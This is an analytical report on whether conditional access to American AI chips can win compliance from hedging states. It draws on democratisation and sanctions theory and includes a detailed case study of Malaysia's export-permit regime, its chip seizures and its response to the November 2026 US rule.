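After the Cold War, Western governments began to make aid and loans depend on elections and respect for human rights. In *International Linkage and Democratization*, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way (2005) asked why this worked in some countries and not in others. They distinguished leverage from linkage. Leverage is how vulnerable a government is to pressure from an outside power, and linkage is the density of a country's economic, political, social and organisational ties to that power. They concluded that diplomatic pressure and conditions on aid were rarely enough by themselves to turn an authoritarian government into a democracy, and that linkage contributed more consistently.

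They tested the idea on all 35 countries they judged to be "competitive authoritarian" at some point between 1990 and 1995. In these countries, opposition parties can compete seriously for power, but the government abuses state power so heavily that the competition is unfair. The sample included Mexico, Taiwan, Ukraine, Kenya and Malaysia.

In *Competitive Authoritarianism*, a conference paper that preceded their book of the same name, Levitsky and Way (2006) gave a country a low leverage score if its economy was larger than $100 billion, if it produced at least a million barrels of oil a day, or if it had nuclear weapons. Somewhat smaller economies and oil producers got a medium score, as did countries where Western governments had a competing aim. In the early 1990s, for instance, Western governments needed the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to help end the war in Bosnia, so they could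 not press him too hard about elections.

A country's score also fell to medium if it had what Levitsky and Way call a "black knight", a rival power able to supply what another withholds. They counted a country as having one if it received substantial foreign aid and more than half of its aid from individual governments came from China, France, Japan or Russia. All other countries got a high score. They measured linkage by combining trade with the United States and the EU, travel there, internet and cable access, and membership of the Organization of American States or a prospect of joining the EU.

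The table combines these scores with the paper's list of which countries were democracies in 2007.

| Democracies in 2007 | High leverage | Medium leverage | Low leverage | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High linkage | 5 of 6 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 9 |
| Medium linkage | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 7 |
| Low linkage | 4 of 17 | 0 of 2 | No cases | 4 of 19 |
| All | 10 of 26 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 14 of 35 |

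Nearly all the countries with dense Western ties became democracies, compared with about a fifth of those with few ties. Ten of the 26 countries most vulnerable to Western pressure democratised, as did four of the nine less vulnerable ones, so leverage made no visible difference overall. But the table cannot show that leverage is useless, because the less vulnerable group is so small and only two of its countries had few Western ties.

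A comparison of three countries illustrates the point about linkage. Cambodia, Mozambique and Nicaragua were all poor and rural, had all been through civil wars in the 1980s, and all held internationally supervised elections when the West had a great deal of leverage over them. Only Nicaragua became a democracy. Its linkage score was 0.72, while Cambodia and Mozambique each scored 0.06.

*Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way 2010), the final version of the study, replaced Ethiopia with Botswana and counted 15 democracies by 2008. Another ten countries had changed governments without becoming democratic, and in the remaining ten the authoritarian government or its chosen successor had stayed in power. No authoritarian government in a high-linkage country lasted until 2008.

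Linkage worked through people inside the country. Where many businesspeople, officials and students had ties to the West, many stood to lose if their government became isolated, so they pressured it themselves. Foreign journalists and campaigners also noticed abuses sooner, which made a Western response more likely. In countries with few such ties, the outcome depended mostly on what Levitsky and Way call organisational power, the strength and cohesion of the state and the ruling party. A government with a loyal police force and a disciplined party could usually outlast foreign criticism.

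Without linkage, rulers under outside pressure tended to comply only with what outsiders checked. Western governments paid most attention to elections, so many rulers held elections but kept harassing journalists and keeping money from the opposition. Eduard Shevardnadze, then president of Georgia, expected Westerners to "make a fuss" about fraud for a few days and then calm down.

#### How strong the evidence is

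Levitsky and Way (2006) report that outcomes matched their theory in 27 of 35 countries, though in two of these, Cambodia and Kenya, the theory allowed for more than one outcome. Belarus was one of the countries that did not match. They had expected Russian support to keep its government in power, but in the 1994 election Russia divided its support between the incumbent and the challenger, Alyaksandr Lukashenka, who won. A state that counts on a rival power to replace what the first supplier withholds may not get it.

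Nicolas van de Walle (2012), an expert on African politics, found the case studies persuasive but the explanation less simple than it appeared. He pointed out in *Between Authoritarianism and Democracy* that three factors with three possible values each give 27 combinations for only three outcomes. Leverage and linkage are also connected through income. Poor countries get the most aid, which gives donors leverage, and they have the fewest trade and travel ties. The bottom left of the table, where most countries stayed authoritarian, is therefore full of poor countries, and poverty may explain part of the result. The linkage score also included the prospect of EU membership, so some of the apparent effect of ties may be the effect of a very large conditional reward.

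Tolstrup (2014), in *External Influence and Democratization*, raised a different objection after studying Russian and European influence in Ukraine and Belarus. Local elites, whom Tolstrup calls gatekeepers, partly control linkage because they can increase or reduce ties with a particular outside power. In AI, ministers decide which foreign cloud companies get land and electricity, and universities choose their research partners. If a government with many American data centres complies with American conditions, the data centres may have made it more cooperative, or it may have invited them because it already wanted to cooperate.

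By the study's original thresholds, the West would have little general leverage over any of the six hedging states today. The smallest of their economies produces roughly $400 billion a year or more, far above the old limit of $100 billion even after adjusting that limit for inflation. Levitsky and Way (2020) also note that the states able to ignore Western pressure for democracy usually had nuclear weapons, oil or vast domestic markets, and India has both nuclear weapons and a vast market. Any leverage Washington gets from chips must therefore come from dependence on the chips themselves. It may be strong in negotiations over data centres but weak in those over foreign policy.

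### What the European Union offered

The EU's enlargement into central and eastern Europe is the best-known case of conditions that worked. *Governance by Conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2004) explains it with the external incentives model, in which a government adopts the EU's rules if the reward outweighs the domestic drawbacks of adopting them. That calculation depends on how clear the conditions are, how large the reward is and how soon it comes, whether the candidate believes the EU's threats and promises, and how much adoption would hurt the government and others with the power to block it.

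For conditions on membership to work, the threat of exclusion and the promise of admission must both be credible. A candidate for EU membership that expects the same answer whatever it does has no reason to change. The EU could credibly threaten to exclude a small applicant because it would lose little by doing so, while the applicant would lose a great deal. Its promise became credible when it opened formal accession talks. Candidates had adopted EU law patchily before then, but afterwards they adopted it quickly and across many fields, including ones where they had no particular wish to change.

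The main failures came when complying would have threatened a leader's hold on power. Vladimír Mečiar, the prime minister of Slovakia in the mid-1990s, ruled by methods that the EU would not accept in a member, and he risked losing power if he gave them up. The EU left Slovakia out of the first group of countries to begin accession talks, but Mečiar did not reform. Slovaks voted him out in 1998, and the new government met the conditions fast enough for Slovakia to join in 2004 with its neighbours. The EU's offer had given Mečiar's opponents a strong argument, which is close to how Levitsky and Way think linkage works.

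Other governments could see from North Macedonia's bid to join the EU that a candidate may accept a demanding condition and then meet a new obstacle. The country changed its name in 2019 to end a long dispute with Greece, which had been blocking its entry. That October, France blocked the start of accession talks. Bulgaria raised its own objections a year later, and the talks did not formally open until 2022.

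The chip trade compares badly with enlargement on several of these points. The Diffusion Rule had clear conditions and large rewards but lasted only four months. The November 2026 rule gives companies clear duties but offers governments no stated reward. American threats are also less credible than they look, because Nvidia wants the sales and the Trump administration wants other countries to build on American technology. A government that has watched Washington promote AI exports might reasonably expect to get most of the chips it wants without giving much in return.

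### Why a state may refuse a good deal

Governments sometimes turn down bargains that would leave them better off. Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) argues that a government facing economic pressure thinks about future disputes as well as the current one. If it expects more conflict with the same power, it fears strengthening that power and gaining a reputation for yielding, and it will accept considerable economic harm to avoid both. An ally that expects few future conflicts can treat a concession as a one-off loss.

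Governments are most eager to use sanctions against their adversaries, even though adversaries are the least likely to give in. Drezner compared American efforts to stop South Korea and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. South Korea, which relied on American protection, dropped its plan to buy a plutonium reprocessing plant in the 1970s. North Korea agreed to freeze its programme in 1994, but it received fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors in return.

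Hedging states fall between these cases, and how they see a demand for customer screening depends on whether they expect further demands. A government that thinks the list of conditions is complete can weigh the burden of screening against the benefit of chips. If it expects Washington to ask next for the removal of Chinese telecoms equipment, it also has to count part of that future dispute as a drawback of agreeing now. Such expectations are hard to dismiss because the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the November 2026 rule.

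Drezner's argument also implies that states will respond differently to the same terms. A state with close defence ties to Washington may accept a condition that a more distant state rejects, even if both would gain and lose the same amount from the chips themselves.

### A simple inequality

The conditions in these theories can be combined into one inequality. It simplifies heavily by treating a government as a single decision-maker that faces one choice and cares only about average results.

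Let V be the value of access to American chips and W the value of the best alternative, such as Chinese chips, older hardware or rented computing power. If the government complies, it incurs a loss K and gets access with probability p_c. If it refuses, it gets access with probability p_n, perhaps because the supplier relents or smugglers provide the chips. In either case, it uses the alternative if it does not get access.

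The expected value of complying is:

p_c V + (1 − p_c) W − K

The expected value of refusing is:

p_n V + (1 − p_n) W

The government should comply if the first expression is larger than the second. Subtracting one from the other and collecting the terms gives:

(p_c − p_n)(V − W) > K

The first bracket is how much compliance changes the chance of getting chips. The second is how much better the chips are than the alternative. Because the two are multiplied, a large value in one cannot make up for a value near zero in the other. Even excellent chips give a supplier no influence if the buyer would get them, or be refused them, whether or not it complied.

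Suppose a government values access to chips at 100, its alternative at 20 and the burden of complying at 30, all in the same arbitrary units. If it refuses, it still has a 30% chance of access. If complying raises that chance to 90%, the expected gain is 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 48, which is more than 30, so the government complies. If complying raises it only to 60%, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24, and the government refuses. The two cases differ only in how much the government trusts the promise of access in return for compliance.

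| Situation | p_c | p_n | W | Expected gain | Decision when K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable promise, firm threat | 0.9 | 0.3 | 20 | 48 | Comply |
| Unreliable promise | 0.6 | 0.3 | 20 | 24 | Refuse |
| Weak threat | 0.9 | 0.6 | 20 | 24 | Refuse |
| Better alternative | 0.9 | 0.3 | 55 | 27 | Refuse |

If the other numbers stay as in the top row, the government stops complying when p_c falls below 67.5%, p_n rises above 52.5%, or the alternative becomes worth more than 50. An alternative supplier can therefore end compliance without matching American chips, as long as their remaining advantage is too small to make up for what the government gives up by complying.

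Delay has a similar effect, which is why Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier included the speed of the reward. Suppose the government must comply now but wait for the gain, and values that gain at a fifth less for each year of waiting. After two years the gain of 48 is worth about 31, which barely justifies complying. After three years it is worth less than 25, which is too little.

Drezner's argument implies that K, the cost of complying, is larger than the administrative cost of screening if a concession now makes a burdensome demand more likely later. Linkage can reduce K, because companies and universities with American partners will support compliance. It may also increase V, the value of access, since a country whose engineers already use American software gets more out of American chips.

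The inequality leaves out the possibility that complying may make the alternative worse, for instance if China retaliates or if a data-centre operator has to stop buying Chinese equipment. A government that complied and then failed to get its American chips would then be worse off than before, so an unreliable promise is even less attractive than the table suggests.

### Predictions for compliance, accession and alignment

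#### Compliance

Customer screening and chip security are the most likely of the three to respond to conditional access, because their cost is modest and an American supplier can see at least some of the results. Compliance should increase after Washington visibly rewards a country for tightening its rules, and decrease after it treats a careful country no better than a careless one. Compliance should also be highest in the activities American officials check.

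A company's incentives to comply can differ from its government's. A data-centre operator that cannot obtain Nvidia chips may have no business left, so V is very large, and p_n is close to zero if BIS enforces its rules. The operator is likely to comply unless Chinese tenants provide most of its income. Because the November 2026 licence for five named countries exempts American-owned buyers, Amazon or Google may build data centres there even if the government does nothing to help BIS. A government content with American-owned computing power therefore has a high p_n and little reason to comply. A government that wants its own companies to own the chips has more to gain from complying.

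#### Accession

For a state deciding whether to join a coalition, p_c and p_n are its chances of access if it signs and if it doesn't. Signing the Pax Silica declaration doesn't guarantee export licences, so the two may be almost equal, which would put the left side of the inequality close to zero. In that case, a state will sign only if signing has almost no drawbacks or brings some other benefit, such as investment or American goodwill, that outweighs them.

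A declaration that requires little of its signatories can attract a varied membership. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates that Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, both joined the initiative, and it presents AI as achieving what decades of diplomacy could not. A less flattering explanation is that the declaration required neither country to concede anything to the other. If the United States began to reserve chips for signatories, joining would become more attractive to states that need chips, but signing would also look more like choosing a side, and K would rise with that perception.

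#### Alignment

A broad turn away from China is a far greater burden than screening. It affects exporters, telecoms companies, investors and the armed forces, many of which gain nothing from AI chips. Chip access alone will therefore probably seldom lead a state to align with the coalition. States that do align will probably do so after a security dispute with China or years of growing ties with the coalition, with chips as one reason among several.

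The same arithmetic shows when conditions push states away. If a government's chance of American access is p, it gains 1 − p from each one-unit improvement in W. With the numbers above, a government that refuses has a 70% chance of needing its alternative, so it gains 0.7. A government that complies gains only 0.1 if the supplier is reliable, but 0.4 if the supplier is unreliable and p_c is 0.6. Unpredictable licensing can thus lead even governments that comply and screen every tenant to spend more each year on Chinese or domestic substitutes.

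### How well these lessons apply to chips

Chip conditions require much less of a ruler than the conditions in the studies of democratisation. A ruler who allows fair elections may lose office or go to prison, while one who requires data centres to identify their customers annoys some companies and perhaps a foreign embassy. Leverage that failed to produce democracy could therefore be enough to produce customer screening, so Levitsky and Way's results probably make chip conditions look less promising than they are. Their results are a better guide to alignment with a coalition, which threatens more people's interests than customer screening does.

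Strong police forces and ruling parties helped authoritarian governments resist pressure for democracy, but complying with conditions on chips takes a competent state, because it involves screening customers and tracking servers. A weak government may fail to comply even if it wants to. An American official who sees chips leaking through a country may not be able to tell inability from bad faith, and punishing a government for inability does nothing to improve its customs inspection.

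The historical setting is a more serious problem. Levitsky and Way's cases come from a period when, as their 2010 book explains, the Soviet collapse had removed the main military, economic and ideological alternative to the West, so they did not need to measure ties to a rival of similar weight. Hedging states have dense ties to both America and China. A Malaysian exporter who fears losing American chips and one who fears losing Chinese orders will press the government in different directions. Linkage to America should still make compliance easier, but how much easier depends on the state's linkage to China.

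Some American advisers want to build those ties through AI itself. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended supporting access to useful AI applications abroad to make the United States the preferred partner and to reduce other countries' demand for their own advanced computing power. If that worked, more foreign businesses and ministries would depend on American AI services, which is a form of linkage. But a government satisfied with those services would also value owning chips less, so offering it chips would have less effect.

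The chip trade offers nothing like EU membership. A country that joined the EU gained a vote in making its rules, money from its budget, and the right of its citizens to work in other member states. Those benefits were large enough to justify many expensive reforms at once, and a new official in Brussels could not take them away by changing a regulation. Chip buyers get a product and usually have no say over the conditions on their next purchase. O'Keefe's proposal comes closer to membership, since recipients would help write the terms and members would restrain the strongest member. Neither the Diffusion Rule nor the November 2026 rule gave foreign governments such a role.

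A power that grants permanent membership can no longer offer its strongest reward once the applicant has joined. Hungary joined the EU in 2004 and had slid back into competitive authoritarianism by 2019, according to Levitsky and Way. Six of the 35 countries in their original study had also become democratic and then regressed. A chip supplier keeps more of its influence because customers come back for each new generation of chips. But the customer faces conditions that never end and may change before the next purchase, which is a good reason to keep looking for another supplier.

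## Malaysia's permit regime for AI chips and the problem of enforcing it

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for advanced AI chips leaving the country or passing through it. American suppliers did not then need a licence to sell such chips to Malaysian-owned companies, and Malaysia had not joined an AI coalition, so this is a case of a state complying without becoming a member. But in December 2026 the trade minister told parliament that officials did not know who was importing the chips they were supposed to monitor.

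### How the permit works

The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) based the permit on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's main export-control law. In 2003, when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya's nuclear programme, Malaysia had no general law against such exports. According to the Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), the act's purpose is to control arms and any activity that may help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

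The act works mainly through a list of strategic items that nobody may export without a permit. Section 12, the "catch-all" section, requires anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that an unlisted item will be used for a "restricted activity" to notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting it. The same duty applies to goods that only pass through Malaysia. AI chips were not on the list, so MITI used section 12. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) describes this as a way to close gaps while the ministry reviewed whether to list the chips.

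MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) defines the chips by total processing performance (TPP), the measure that BIS uses. It covers data-centre chips in two ways:

- any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800;
- chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92, where density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19 and it qualifies on both counts. The directive also covers some weaker chips at lower densities, but it excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres. A server is covered if it contains a covered chip. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that MITI largely adopted the American definitions, so an exporter who knows a chip's American classification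 can usually work out the Malaysian one.

MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* sets out the procedure. An exporter or freight forwarder checks the product against the thresholds. If the product meets them, or if the company can't tell, it emails an assessment form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before shipping. On the form, the company must give the product's model, quantity, route and intended use, along with the end user's name and address. It must also state whether the end user is a military body and whether the end user has been sanctioned.

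The secretariat then decides whether the shipment needs a permit. If it does, the exporter must include the manufacturer's classification and a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin in its application. The rules also apply in free commercial zones, including the one at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. MITI tells companies to watch for shell companies, large orders from unknown firms, and data centres that buy unusually many chips for no clear purpose.

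An individual who knowingly breaks the notification rule faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million (about $2.4 million), or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. The maximums are half as large for someone who acted without knowledge.

### A weapons law applied to AI chips

MITI announced that "all exports" of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit. The directive it issued the same day covers chips from any country, but exporters have a duty to notify only if they know or suspect that the chips will serve a restricted activity. The act defines a restricted activity as work on weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that deliver them, or dealings with people engaged in such work.

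Suppose a trader in Penang wants to send a hundred H100s to a Chinese internet company that will use them to train a chatbot. American law forbids the shipment without a licence, but the trader may have no reason to suspect a link to weapons. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the law firm Rahmat Lim, concludes that on a plain reading of Malaysia's rules, such a trader does not have to notify MITI. Baker McKenzie likewise questioned how closely MITI would examine exports to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

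In its guideline, the ministry goes further than the directive and asks for the form whenever a product meets the technical thresholds. But the offence is failing to comply with section 12, and a company that skipped the form could argue that the section did not apply to it. Prosecutors would have an easier case against a smuggler who lied on a customs declaration, because a false declaration is an offence whatever the chips are for.

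If MITI put the chips on the regular list, exporters would need a permit whether or not they suspected anything. MITI promised in July 2025 to consider listing them. *MITI directive on export transshipment and transit of advanced artificial intelligence chips*, by the Malaysian law firm DNH, describes the directive as part of a wider reform that includes amendments to the act proposed for 2026. Malaysia still called the chips "unlisted strategic goods" in a notification to the World Trade Organization dated 17 July 2026 (*Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*), and MITI does not appear to have listed them by early December.

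The requirement for a re-export licence gives American decisions some force in Malaysian law. If BIS refuses to let a company re-export chips to China, that company cannot complete a Malaysian permit application. MITI therefore doesn't have to judge which Chinese buyers are acceptable or write a rule that names China. But the requirement works only for shipments that MITI knows about.

### Chips that stay in Malaysia

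The permit applies to AI chips leaving Malaysia. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that Malaysia requires no licence to import them and does not make data centres disclose their end users. The permit therefore does not cover remote access to chips in Malaysia.

That omission protects a large business. Industry sources told Teoh in November 2026 that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity served the Chinese market. Nobody can check this estimate against official records because operators do not have to report their customers. It also includes ordinary servers, so it does not show how many AI chips Chinese companies use.

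Nvidia reportedly demands more than the Malaysian government does. According to Teoh, the company requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. Nvidia can enforce these terms by refusing to supply a partner, a threat data-centre operators have to take seriously. It also learns things about the Malaysian market that the ministry does not know.

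Nvidia's ceiling is far looser than the November 2026 rule. Under a 49% ceiling, a partner with a 50-megawatt AI data centre could sell about 24 megawatts of capacity to Chinese customers, while a cluster of H100s reaches the BIS threshold of 12 million TPP at roughly one megawatt. The partner could therefore comply with Nvidia's ceiling and still need an American licence for most of its Chinese business. Because the ceiling is a percentage, a partner that doubles its data centre can also double its Chinese sales.

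Nvidia has mixed motives as a screener because it wants to avoid trouble with BIS but sells more chips if its partners find more customers. A ceiling just below half keeps Chinese customers in the minority but preserves the demand that helps pay for new data centres.

### Why Malaysia acted in July 2025

The United States had been asking Malaysia to act for months. In March 2025 Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, told the Financial Times that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia also looked into reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in the country to develop AI, but found no evidence of illicit trade, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

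On 4 July, Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Three days later, President Trump wrote to the Malaysian government to announce a 25% tariff from 1 August. MITI issued its directive on 14 July, while Malaysia and the United States were negotiating over tariffs.

American pressure therefore explains at least the timing of the permit requirement. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes the requirement directly to that pressure. Khoo Mohd Sani's *AI Chip Trade Permit Ensures Malaysia's Compliance, Credibility* quotes an adviser at the Pacific Research Center of Malaysia, who similarly said the day after the announcement that Malaysia was acting "because we value our overall relationship with the US".

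But Washington had asked Malaysia in March to monitor chips coming in, and MITI instead controlled chips going out. A government that was simply yielding would probably have done what Washington asked. The same adviser observed that the export controls left Malaysian data centres unaffected. Data centres bring Malaysia land sales, construction work and electricity revenue, while servers in transit through its airports bring little more than handling fees. In terms of the previous section's inequality, MITI chose a form of compliance with a small K.

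The ministry may also have wanted to forestall the draft rule. It said it was responding to growing international concern that Malaysia could become a transshipment hub for illegal chips (Kamil, 2025, *MITI*). Malaysian negotiators could cite the domestic permit when they argued that an American licence requirement was unnecessary. The draft did not become a rule in 2025, but Malaysia might have avoided it even without the permit. Thailand avoided it too, and BIS published no general replacement for the Diffusion Rule that year.

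The permit's effect on tariffs is also hard to establish. The United States set Malaysia's rate at 19% from August 2025, the same as for Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines, so the tariff schedule shows no sign of a discount for the permit. A trade agreement with provisions on export controls followed in October. Badrul Hisham (2025), in *Strengthening Strategic Trade Governance in the Semiconductor Age*, writes that without the agreement Malaysia risked tariffs of 24% or more on nearly 12% of its export lines. Those lines included semiconductor products, so the government had much more at stake in the talks than access to AI chips.

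Badrul Hisham, of Malaysia's Khazanah Research Institute, sees the directive mainly as reassurance for multinational companies, which prefer countries where they run little risk of breaking export controls. The ministry's statement supports this view, because in it the ministry told companies to follow their international obligations to avoid "secondary sanctions", meaning penalties on firms that deal with a sanctioned party. The president of the Malaysia Semiconductor Industry Association also welcomed the permit as a sign of seriousness, but asked the government to explain what companies had to report.

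The government had this investment to protect, but the figures count approved projects, and companies may spend the money over several years or not at all.

| Period | Approved data-centre investment | Share of all approved investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | RM1.25 billion | 0.4% |
| January–June 2026 | RM95.8 billion | 43.9% |
| January–September 2026 | RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) | 35.2% |

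The 2021 and half-year figures come from Teoh. The nine-month figure, which covers 86 data-centre and cloud projects, comes from Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. Subtracting the half-year total from the nine-month total leaves RM27.7 billion for July to September 2026, compared with an average of RM47.9 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. Approvals may therefore have slowed before BIS issued its rule in November, but a few very large projects can distort a single quarter, and the two totals may define data-centre investment slightly differently.

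The best explanation for what MITI chose to control is that it wanted to protect this boom, while American pressure explains the timing. Malaysia offered to stop smugglers from using its airports but kept its data centres open to Chinese customers. The offer was sincere, but it did not cover the use of chips that increasingly worried Washington over the following year.

### The enforcement record

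The public evidence of enforcement consists mainly of seizures at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. On 5 June 2026, customs officers inspecting the airport's free trade zone found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth RM52.9 million. The paperwork described them as computer components. On 15 October, officers found another 30 servers, worth RM49.5 million and declared as electronic components, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). Both shipments were bound for another Asian country without the necessary permit.

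Customs linked at least five cases to the same smuggling network and put the total value of the seized chips at more than RM100 million. The June and October shipments alone add up to RM102.4 million, so the other cases must have been small unless the true total is well above RM100 million.

Officials did not name the chips, the buyers or the destination. They called in a Malaysian company that had handled each shipment to help with the investigation. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) reports in *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* that nobody had been arrested by the October briefing. Malaysia has announced no prosecutions under the directive and has published no figures on how many companies have submitted assessment forms or how many permits MITI has granted or refused. Without such figures, it is impossible to tell whether the seizures represent most of the illegal traffic or a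 tiny part of it.

The seizures show that the permit has some practical use, because it gives customs officers legal grounds to hold servers that are only passing through, even in a free trade zone. But the servers were found through inspections rather than the 30-day notice. Smugglers who label servers as electronic components are unlikely to notify the ministry, so it mainly collects information from companies that intend to obey the law.

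The amounts are also modest. If each of the 102 servers held eight chips, customs stopped about 800 chips in the two shipments. That is close to the number of H100s one Chinese company can rent from a data centre before the November 2026 rule applies. The maximum fine for a company, RM20 million, is about 40% of the value of either shipment. A smuggling network would also lose the servers, but if most of its shipments got through, it could treat the fine and the lost servers as business expenses.

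Both shipments came from abroad and were on their way elsewhere, so they provide no evidence about whether anyone has removed chips from Malaysian data centres. That question became the central issue in November.

### The response to the November 2026 rule

Malaysia's second test began shortly before the new American rule, in the second week of November, when allegations spread that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia customer, had helped divert chips to China. Megaspeed denies this. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rented space in local data centres.

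On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought chips to use in data centres. This was a fair description of Malaysian law, given what the permit covers. Johari also said the government was considering a new law to monitor data centres. It would require companies planning to build a data centre to disclose the operator, the location and the number of AI chips they were bringing in.

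On 13 November MITI denied having cleared Speedmatrix and said it was checking with customs whether any imported chips had since left the country. By 18 November, two days after BIS released its rule, Malaysia was investigating the subsidiary, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

That day Johari told data-centre operators to comply with the American rule, which he presented as helpful because it would give investors "clear direction". Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to explain the licensing requirements and what they meant for data centres that serve third parties. The government would notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the official details. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports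 that Malaysian industry leaders also called for clearer guidance and support with American licensing.

The deputy trade minister told parliament on 19 November that Malaysia would conduct its own review of chip shipments. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that officials would examine whether companies had re-exported chips and whether the shipments complied with Malaysian law. Data-centre operators that wanted American chips also had to meet American standards.

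On 24 November, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. MITI said the same day that its investment agency would notify every data-centre operator and advise them not to host the seven companies, rent space to them or provide them with services (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). The US list placed three of the companies in Malaysia, but MITI said one of them was not a Malaysian entity.

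The government complied quickly, but only by issuing advice. Malaysia has not made it an offence for a data centre to serve a large Chinese customer without an American licence. An operator that ignores the advice risks losing its supply of chips and might be blacklisted, but Washington would impose both penalties.

#### Banks and investors

Lenders reacted before the rule existed. By 13 November, banking executives had told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. One said that no lender would deal with a company once the United States had begun investigating it. YTL Power, whose parent group is one of Nvidia's Malaysian cloud partners, lost RM5.5 billion that week, an eighth of its market value.

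Later in the month, a property consultant in Johor gave Mustaffa a calmer account, saying that investors had not left but that projects could struggle to raise money if they relied heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply. A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project thought that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-east Asia might never materialise. Most of these sources were anonymous and had a commercial interest in the outcome, so their figures are best treated as evidence of the mood in the industry.

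A bank can still make an operator screen its customers sooner than a ministry can, because it can ask for a list of tenants before it lends, without waiting for parliament to pass a law. Malaysia's data-centre industry is especially exposed to such demands because so much of its planned growth hasn't been built. Tan's article reports that 55 of the 117 approved data centres are operating, and Mustaffa puts the maximum power demand of all 117 at about 23.5 gigawatts, roughly 17 times the 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in Teoh's report. The owners of the unbuilt data centres still need loans, and non-American owners that want AI chips will also need American licences.

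#### The limits of cooperation

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, worth RM233 billion, but would not accept conditions that kept China or other countries from investing or producing chips in Malaysia (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

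Anwar was offering compliance without alignment, and approved investment explains why he would want to keep the two apart. According to Mustaffa, the United States was the largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion across all industries, but China and Singapore followed with around RM38 billion each. On 6 December, Anwar called the effect of the American restrictions worrying but under control and said that two ministers would assess it, as reported in Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). The rule was then less than three weeks old. Operators that already served large Chinese customers had until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, so nobody could yet tell how many would apply or give up the business.

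### Records that Malaysia does not have

According to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026), Johari told parliament on 1 December that officials were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. "We don't even know who are importing these chips," he said, and he had asked Washington to "give us a list". The News International adds that Malaysia could use the names to build a public registry and check that the chips stay in the country.

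A government that wanted to enforce American conditions fully would need several kinds of information, and different companies hold each of them.

| Information needed | Who probably has it | What Malaysia required in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who imported the chips | Nvidia, server makers and distributors | Ordinary customs declarations, but no import licence |
| Where the chips are now | Data-centre operators | No general duty to report; the proposed law would cover new projects |
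| Who is using them | Operators and, in part, Nvidia | No duty to disclose end users |
| Which chips are leaving | Exporters and freight forwarders | Notice 30 days in advance |

Customs declarations are of limited use for tracking AI chips because international tariff codes generally group AI servers with other computers. An official therefore cannot simply search a database for every H100 that has arrived. In its notification to the WTO, Malaysia described the chips but gave no specific tariff code.

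The lack of import records also weakens the permit. Suppose a data centre imports a thousand chips and secretly sends two hundred to China under a false label. If officials knew that a thousand had arrived, they could count the eight hundred on site and ask about the rest. Without a record of arrivals, the count would not show that any were missing. Johari said on 18 November that Malaysia could act only if someone identified the re-exporter and produced the shipping documents, but without a record of arrivals, the government would struggle to find those documents itself.

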